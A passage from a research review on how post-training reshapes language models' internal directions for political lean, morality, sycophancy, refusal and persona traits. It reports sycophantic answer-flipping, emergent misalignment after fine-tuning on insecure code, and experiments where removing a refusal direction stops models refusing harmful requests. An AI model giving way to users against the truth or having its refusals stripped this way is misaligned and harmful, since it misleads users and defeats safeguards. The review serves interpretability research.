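The two papers can be reconciled in several ways. The post-trained model may respond to the full direction but hardly at all to the individual features. The pushes may also have differed in size, since *The Amplifying Mirror* scaled them to 15–30% of the activation's length and *The Neutral Mask* used fixed strengths. Or the model may still use the direction when it continues a text but use it much less when it answers as an assistant, which would be a real disconnection, but only in the assistant's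 turn. To test these explanations, one would steer both models along the full direction, with and without the template, and compare how quickly the text's slant changes as the push gets stronger.

The results suggest that the anti-Biden direction existed in some form before post-training, since a direction found in the post-trained model changed the base model's text at least once. They don't show whether post-training made the answers neutral by rescaling the representation or by disconnecting it, though Tam reports signs of each.

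### Moral directions in seven pairs of models

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. Their directions for all five foundations separated moral from non-moral Reddit posts in every base model, so post-training can't have created these distinctions. What it did to them differed between model families:

| Model | Change in separation (in standard deviations) | Effect of steering on questionnaire answers (slope), base → post-trained |
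|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care up by 0.35 | 0.41 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity up by 0.25 | 0.13 → 2.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All five down, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Fell by a factor of about 2 to 4 |

The larger Qwen models mostly changed in the same direction as the small one, but their separation changed less. In Llama 3.1 70B, no foundation changed by more than 0.14. The directions also became more consistent across layers in both Llama models. The share of layers in which moral posts scored lower than the others fell from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

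Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring, but they measured how well each model's directions separate the posts, which isn't enough to tell what kind of change took place. They didn't measure the angle between a base model's direction and its post-trained counterpart, and a direction could rotate and still separate posts just as well. Separation could also rise because the direction had become stronger, because posts about the same foundation had become more alike, or because a direction built from one-sentence scenes had begun to fit Reddit posts better.

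The comparison is also somewhat biased against the post-trained models. The team measured the change at the layer where the base model separated the posts best, so if post-training moved the peak to another layer, this counts as a loss. This may explain part of the decline in the Qwen models. The increases in Llama and Mistral are more credible because they occurred despite the bias.

The steering results have a different weakness. A base model that hasn't learned to answer with a number on the rating scale may hardly respond to steering in any direction. The twentyfold increase in Mistral's response could mean that post-training connected moral directions to the model's answers, or that it taught the model to use rating scales. Steering the same models along a non-moral direction, using questions about food, for instance, would help to distinguish these explanations. Better use of the scale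 doesn't easily explain the decline in the Qwen models, because it should have increased their response.

The Llama 3.1 8B results go against Tam's suggestion that the disconnection may hold for other values too. In this pair of models, which Tam also studied, the effect of moral directions on questionnaire ratings more than tripled after post-training, from about 0.08 points on a five-point scale to 0.28 at the strongest push. Both findings could be right, because ratings are a different kind of output from political prose. Post-training might strengthen the link between values and ratings while weakening the one between partisanship and opinions in free text.

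Yu and colleagues also report that the SAE features of the base Llama model matched fairness and loyalty best, while those of the post-trained model matched care and sanctity best. They attribute the difference to post-training. But the two models' autoencoders were trained on different texts and had different rules for which features may be active, which could also have changed the ranking.

### The same heads produce moral verdicts

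Patching allows a closer comparison, because each head in the post-trained model has an exact counterpart in the base model. Liga and colleagues calculated each head's average share of the effect on moral verdicts and correlated these shares between the two versions of each model. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 across the seven model pairs. Within a single model, Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation between the shares for moral prompt pairs and those for prompt pairs about other norms was 0.76. Changing the kind of prompt thus altered the heads' shares more than post-training did.

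The size of the effects changed much more, at least in small models. After post-training, the sum of the effects on moral pairs over all heads fell by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B, 46% in Qwen 2.5 3B, 33% in Llama 3.2 3B and 13% in Gemma 2B. Among the larger models, it fell by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose by 13% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 20% in Qwen 2.5 14B.

The total can shrink without the moral judgment weakening. Suppose a base model gives 45% probability to the positive answer words and 15% to the negative ones. The team's score is the difference, 0.30. If post-training makes the model more likely to write something else, such as "a complex question", those probabilities might fall to 22.5% and 7.5%. The score would then be 0.15, and the heads' effects would also fall by about half, even though the positive words would still be three times as likely as the negative ones. Measuring the ratio of the two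 probabilities instead of their difference would show whether this happened.

Liga and colleagues gave both the base and post-trained models plain text without a chat template. This avoids the problem in Tam's comparison, but it also means their results may be weak evidence about a post-trained model in conversation. Nearly everyone agrees which version in each pair is better, so developers had little reason to change the model's verdicts through post-training. Post-training seems to have kept the existing mechanism for these questions. Contested political questions could be different, because developers may want the assistant to give no verdict on them.

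### Do political answers move left?

Comparing models' answers before and after post-training can show whether the answers changed, but not where in the model the change occurred. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They placed the answers on a scale fitted to the voters, on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

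The Falcon and Qwen base models were near the centre, and the Llama base model was at −1.73. After post-training, all three were at about −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. Qwen had moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. A later edition of the survey gave similar results. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the lean or greatly amplified it.

The base models' central scores are hard to interpret. The models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers on these questions, but a model with no political position could produce the same mix by always answering "Support", if that is the liberal answer to about half of the questions. When the team reversed the order of the two options, most answers stayed the same, but this check wouldn't detect a preference for the word "Support". The team excluded one base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose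 the first option.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found a similar difference in free-text answers from older Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. They used 89 political statements and a rewritten version of each that expressed the opposite view. Base models scored near zero, and post-trained ones were generally further left. A score near zero is ambiguous here too, because a model also gets one if it agrees with both a statement and its opposite.

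It is better to question a base model in a format it can continue. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave models 60 questions with a Swiss politician's answers, then asked them to predict that politician's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members of parliament and subtracted the politicians' actual rate of agreement from the average predicted rate. The table shows this difference for Llama 3.1 70B in percentage points, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

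| Subject of the statement | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Free market | +0.6 | +4.2 |
| Redistribution | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| State security measures | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| Environment | +4.5 | +10.8 |
| Crime | −2.9 | −18.8 |
| Digitalisation | −23.5 | +0.9 |
| A parent staying at home full-time | +21.0 | −26.5 |

The two economic statements show no sign of a general shift to the left, and the average size of the errors was almost the same before and after post-training (9.2 and 9.4 points). The post-trained model was also much better at using the politicians' earlier answers, predicting 84% of individual responses correctly, up from 55%.

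The clearest exception is the statement that it is best for a child when one parent stays at home. About 30% of the politicians agreed with it. The base model predicted 51% agreement and the post-trained model about 3%. The post-trained model's accuracy was exactly what it would get by answering "no" for every politician, so for this question it seems not to have used their other 60 answers.

These results don't contradict the shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found in the same model, because the task is different. Predicting a particular politician's answer requires knowledge of how political views go together, and post-training seems to have left that knowledge mostly intact or made it easier to use. On the parenting question, the model's own default may have interfered with its predictions.

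*The Neutral Mask* attributes the left lean in other studies to forced-choice questions, but question format is unlikely to explain the whole lean. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) examined whole news articles written by language models, with no forced choice, and found a significant political shift only in the post-trained models. Several of these, including Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4, had a marked tendency to produce left-wing content. The models are older than Tam's, though, and news articles may be more prone to slant than encyclopaedic descriptions.

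Research on other social biases is another reason to compare several formats. According to the overview in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), post-trained models often show less bias when a question explicitly mentions a social group, but indirect tests may still detect it. If the same holds for politics, a model could give neutral answers about Medicare for All and still favour one side in tasks that don't look political, such as choosing which sources to cite.

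### Tracing the lean to the training data

If post-training moves models to the left, its data might contain the reason. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used two language models to classify samples of the English documents used to train Olmo 3:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
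| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining on selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is much more one-sided, with more left-leaning than right-leaning texts. The true imbalance may be larger, because in tests on news articles the classifier missed left-leaning texts more often than right-leaning ones.

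The team also measured the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They presented 239 statements in 72 versions each and sampled 30 answers to every version. Some versions were negated or reversed, which should largely cancel a tendency to agree with everything. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, though more weakly, and on two issues it had no significant position. These results are better evidence about base models than a single score near the centre. At least in Olmo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing lean, or made the model express it more consistently.

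The assistant-style data in Olmo 3's pretraining may have contributed to the base model's lean. Answers from Pythia, an older model whose training data predate ChatGPT, showed no significant lean on four of the eight issues and slightly favoured restricting migration. But many of Pythia's answers were unusable, so the lack of a clear lean could just reflect its difficulty with the questions.

Across the eight issues, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.91 to 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish causation. It also doesn't show which data matter, because the positions in the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Olmo 3's positions would therefore probably correlate almost as strongly with those in Pythia's training data,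 which Olmo 3 wasn't trained on. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of opinions on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between models' leanings and their post-training data.

### Training the same model on different examples

Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations with GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (machine-written instructions and responses). They tested the models repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral.

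The same base model developed different positions depending on the dataset it was trained on. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca changed neutrality by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat teaches neutrality because the GPT-3.5 answers in it are often cautious and noncommittal.

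A model can therefore learn to be neutral early in fine-tuning by imitating another assistant, without any instruction to be politically balanced. Llama 3.1 could have lost its base version's partisan voice in this way.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization usually does little to change the positions set by supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same positions and so provide little signal for changing them. When they built preference pairs whose answers expressed clearly different values, training did change the models' positions, and different algorithms produced different results from the same pairs.

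However, the changes from training on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset, weren't always small. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 0.20 with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a simplified variant of DPO. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. With DPO, support rose by only 0.01, while opposition rose by 0.10.

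The models became less neutral with all three methods, on all three topics the team reports for this dataset. Tam attributes Llama 3.1's neutrality to preference-based training, but Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that supervised fine-tuning is at least as likely a source. Meta alternated the two over six rounds and used its own data, so separating their effects in Llama itself would require checkpoints from the individual rounds.

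## Sycophancy, refusal and persona directions before and after post-training

Base models already have directions for truth and for the moral foundations, so post-training can't have created them. The best evidence that post-training can create or reorient a disposition comes from behaviours that differ sharply between assistants and base models, such as agreeing with the user or refusing a request.

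### Giving way to a misleading cue

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied it together with several related weaknesses. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, using seven kinds of cue. In the simplest, the user says they believe the answer is C when it is A. Others include a fake earlier turn in which the assistant chose C, an irrelevant fact that points to C, and worked examples with wrong answers.

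The model had to reply with a single letter. A pair of prompts counted as flipped if the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's letter when the cue was present, and as resisted if it answered correctly both times. The table shows the team's counts for base and post-trained models, with flips as a share of all flipped and resisted pairs in brackets.

| Model family | Flips, base model | Flips, post-trained model |
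|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 (0.3%) | 5,953 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 (1.6%) | 5,222 (32%) |
| Mistral 7B | 95 (6.6%) | 5,626 (50%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 (7.6%) | 7,146 (65%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 (54%) | 3,677 (24%) |

In four families, the base model had less than 5% as many flipped pairs as the post-trained model. Far fewer of the base models' pairs qualified as either flipped or resisted, so the gap for Mistral and OLMo is smaller, though still large, when flips are measured as a percentage of qualifying pairs. Gupta and colleagues note that base models rarely gave a usable answer to prompts containing a misleading argument, so a low count doesn't show that a base model resisted the argument. The OLMo 2 base model, for example, had no flipped pairs and no resisted ones after a misleading argument.

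Qwen is a real exception, since its base model gave in more than twice as often as its post-trained model. Its developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. The base model may have learned to give in from that data, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

In each post-trained model, the team built one direction per cue by subtracting the average activation for prompts where the model resisted the cue from the average for prompts where the cue flipped its answer. When tested on a question dataset not used to build them, the directions had an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting a direction while the model ran restored the right answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction. Balancing the answer letters changed the average AUC by at most 0.04, so the directions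 don't just encode a preference for certain letters.

There is no single sycophancy direction, though. A fake earlier answer and a user's suggestion both point the model to a particular answer letter, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only −0.25 to 0.40, depending on the model. The results cover only immediate answers. In a pilot with step-by-step reasoning, the directions seemed much weaker and mostly unrelated to those for immediate answers.

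### Labels borrowed from the post-trained model

Most base models flipped too rarely to provide a direction of their own, so Gupta and colleagues labelled each prompt by whether the post-trained model had flipped or resisted. They then ran the base model on the same prompts and tested whether its activations separated the two groups. The post-trained model might simply flip on harder questions, and the base model's activations could also reflect difficulty, so they repeated the test with the cue removed from every prompt as a control. The table shows average AUCs for the four families other than Qwen.

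| Cue | Post-trained model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Five other cues, average | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The base models reacted to an explicit suggestion but hardly to the other cues. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the signal three to five times stronger. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because they measured the base models against the control and the post-trained models against chance. When both are measured against chance (0.5), the average over all six cues is about 0.07 above chance for the base models and 0.25 above for the post-trained models. The second figure is nearly four times the first, so their estimate still holds.

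They also conclude that post-training reorients the signal, because the base and post-trained directions had average cosines of only 0.04 to 0.10 in these families. This conclusion is less certain because, if two groups hardly differ, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, which pushes the cosine towards zero. Even within the post-trained Llama model, directions for the same cue from different question datasets had an average cosine of 0.47.

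The borrowed labels also limit what a weak signal in the base model can mean. Every prompt in both groups contains the cue, so even if the base model represents that the user believes the answer is C, this doesn't help the probe separate the prompts on which the later model gave way from those on which it resisted. The probe has to predict whether another model will give way on a particular question, and a base model that doesn't give way is unlikely to compute that. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training mostly creates the disposition to give way, but weak evidence about whether base models represent what the user believes.

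Chat markers may also have put the base models at a disadvantage, since the team prepared the prompts for both versions with the post-trained model's tokenizer. The markers probably affected Qwen's base model less, which may partly explain why it is the exception.

### Which training stage changes sycophancy

Gupta and colleagues also compared OLMo 2's checkpoints and found that most of the change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Among questions the model answered correctly without the cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after this stage. The directions at this stage already had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model and predicted flips about as well.

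Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, compared training methods more directly. They trained copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model to be more or less sycophantic, or more or less prone to repeating themselves, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), or one after the other. For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen feed-forward neurons whose activity predicted it and found the main axes along which those neurons varied. They then compared the axes before and after training:

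overlap = average of cos² over the angles between the two sets of axes

An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. When DPO followed SFT, the overlap was between 0.60 and 0.72, so DPO did not undo the shift from SFT. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimization mostly changes how the model uses the geometry it has. DPO was the only form of reward optimization they tested, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

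However, DPO also changed the models' behaviour much less. On one measure of sycophancy, the copies that DPO had trained to be more and less sycophantic scored 0.37 and 0.34, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 for SFT. Training that barely affects a behaviour would probably leave its geometry in place. A fairer test would compare the two methods after both have changed the behaviour equally.

"Rewrite" is also a strong word for what SFT did. After SFT alone, the base model's axes still separated the presence of the behaviour from its absence 81–97% as well as the fine-tuned model's own axes did, and in most runs the difference was small.

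Even so, both studies found the largest change at SFT, as Bhatia and colleagues did for political positions. One reason may be that SFT trains a model on answers written by someone else, while DPO measures each change against the model's own starting probabilities.

### Refusal directions

Du and colleagues got a very different result for refusal than for truthfulness, where the base model's direction worked well after post-training. They computed a refusal direction in each model from its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding the direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful ones. The table shows how often the answers began with a refusal phrase.

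| Post-trained model and test | Unchanged | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, added on harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, added on harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, removed on harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, added on harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |
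| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removed on harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction had almost no effect on the post-trained model. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the two models' directions was also very low. Du and colleagues took these directions from different token positions and under different prompt templates, which could explain some of the difference. In Gemma, they used the same layer and the last token for both models, and the transfer still failed.

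The small Qwen model is a partial exception. Removing the base model's direction cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 13%, so at least part of its refusal mechanism must have existed before post-training.

Transfer from the post-trained model to the base model does work, according to earlier experiments that Du and colleagues cite and did not repeat. An invented example shows how transfer can work in only one direction. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records how harmful a request is, and another makes the later layers write a refusal. The directions, computed from harmful minus harmless requests, might look like this:

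| Direction from | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.5 |
| Post-trained model | 1 | 4 |

In both models, only the refusal coordinate affects the answer. Adding the post-trained direction to the base model raises that coordinate by 4, while adding the base direction to the post-trained model raises it by only 0.5. The base model could already turn a high refusal coordinate into a refusal, and post-training trained it to raise that coordinate in response to harmful requests. If this is right, post-training connected the base model's existing representation of harmfulness to its existing ability to refuse. This idea has some independent support, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues (whose own study is discussed below) cite a finding that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

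The Llama results only partly fit this example. The base direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, and made Tulu 3, another developer's SFT model built on the same base, refuse 85%. Meta's post-trained model refused only 8%, so it seems to have become less responsive to the base direction. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training may have reduced that model's general tendency to refuse.

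A single direction may also not fully describe refusal. Removing Tulu's own direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal involves more than one direction. If so, a base model and its post-trained version could share a set of refusal directions, with a different one working best in each.

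These experiments used requests for plainly harmful material, so they don't show how a model declines to give a political opinion. It might treat the request as harmful, or it might recognise a contested topic and summarise both sides, and these responses could depend on different directions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often refused to answer as a conservative in Kabir's study, which would make a good test case. If removing the ordinary refusal direction stopped these refusals, they would probably have the same source as refusals of harmful requests.

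### Characters in the base model

Persona vectors, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract one from only a description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions that bring out the trait and under instructions that suppress it, and a second model checks that the answers followed the instructions. The vector is the difference between the first model's average activations on the two sets of answers.

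In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous characters at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers used third-person descriptions instead. They described someone called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet.

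The first usable vectors in Olmo 3 appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors from very early checkpoints still steered the post-trained model, although their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Assistant-style data can't explain these early vectors, because the developers added it much later. The results were similar in Apertus 8B, except that vectors for evil from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained model.

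Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. In Olmo 3, SFT did not reduce the effect of steering towards evil or sycophancy, but most of that effect disappeared at the DPO stage. This need not conflict with the studies that found the largest change at SFT, because how much steering along an old vector changes a model's text is a different measure from how often the model gives way without steering.

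A similar distinction, between knowledge of a trait and a disposition, explains how sycophancy can appear within the first 1% of pretraining in one study and mostly after pretraining in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' persona vector separates text about a flatterer from text about the opposite kind of person, a difference that any good predictor of human writing has to learn. Gupta and colleagues' directions reflect a disposition, since they separate the questions on which the model itself accepts a misleading cue from those on which it doesn't. One could test how the two are related by steering a base model with the persona vector and checking whether it then accepts more misleading cues.

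Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an activation direction that represents the assistant's character. They had three post-trained models play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across these roles from the average activation when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction nearly matched the main axis along which the roles differed, which had reviewers and analysts at one end and bards and hermits at the other.

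For Gemma 2 27B, Lu and colleagues also ran the base model on the post-trained model's answers and found almost the same axes. This is limited evidence that the axes exist before post-training, because both models processed the same text, and a pirate's answers are already worded differently from an analyst's. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that added the assistant direction to two base models as they continued phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations then described the speaker more often as a therapist or consultant and less often as having a spiritual purpose. They conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that associations such as being an AI are added later.

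### Features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this effect at OpenAI, with access to GPT-4o's internals. They trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong advice or insecure code.

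The most influential of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary documents is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The team suggests that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplifies them because a malicious character makes the bad answers more probable. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, which would be surprising if the first round of fine-tuning had created a new character.

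The base model also seems to influence the result in other ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a pretrained model's activations on the test questions partly predicted how aligned its answers to them would be after narrow fine-tuning.

But there may be no single malicious persona that every base model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on two copies of Olmo 3.1 32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the first model's misalignment direction from the second made the second more misaligned, while removing the second model's own direction made it less misaligned. Earlier work had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from different datasets. The new result suggests that the training data help determine which direction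 produces the misalignment, even when the starting model is the same.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a general theory from Marks and colleagues, describes AI assistants in much the same terms as the OpenAI team does. Outsiders can't check it on Anthropic's current models without the models' weights.

### Inherited concepts and acquired habits

These results suggest a simple proposal: pretraining supplies a model's concepts, and post-training builds the assistant's habits of response. The transfer experiments mostly agree with it:

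| Property | Base direction in the post-trained model | Post-trained direction in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Works | Not reported |
| Character traits | Mostly works | Not reported |
| Assistant character | Not reported | Works |
| Refusal | Mostly fails | Works |
| Giving way to a cue | Not reported | Not reported |

The case for acquired habits rests on the last two rows. For refusal, the base model can apparently use the post-trained direction, so post-training can't have created everything that links that direction to the answer. For sycophancy, the evidence comes only from behaviour and borrowed labels, because Gupta and colleagues did not steer one version of a model with the other's direction.

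Several cases don't fit the proposal because some habits exist before post-training. Qwen 2.5's base model gives way to misleading cues more often than its post-trained version, and the Llama 3.1 base model refused 21% of harmful requests. The attention heads that produce moral verdicts play nearly the same role in base and post-trained models. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already had a political lean, so even a default position on policy need not come from post-training.

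Other concepts appear or change during post-training. Minder and colleagues found features that seemed specific to the post-trained model, for false statements by the user and for the model's own emotions. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents negated statements.

The proposal may also succeed partly because labels for concepts usually describe the text, whereas labels for habits usually describe the post-trained model's own behaviour. This difference matters, because the researchers could find a direction for the habit in the one base model that had it, Qwen 2.5's, which gave way often enough to provide its own labels. Subtracting that direction restored 5.5% of the flipped answers, about seven times as many as a random direction did. A fairer test would first bring out the habit in other base models, for example with a few sample dialogues in the prompt, and then compare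 directions based on each model's own choices.
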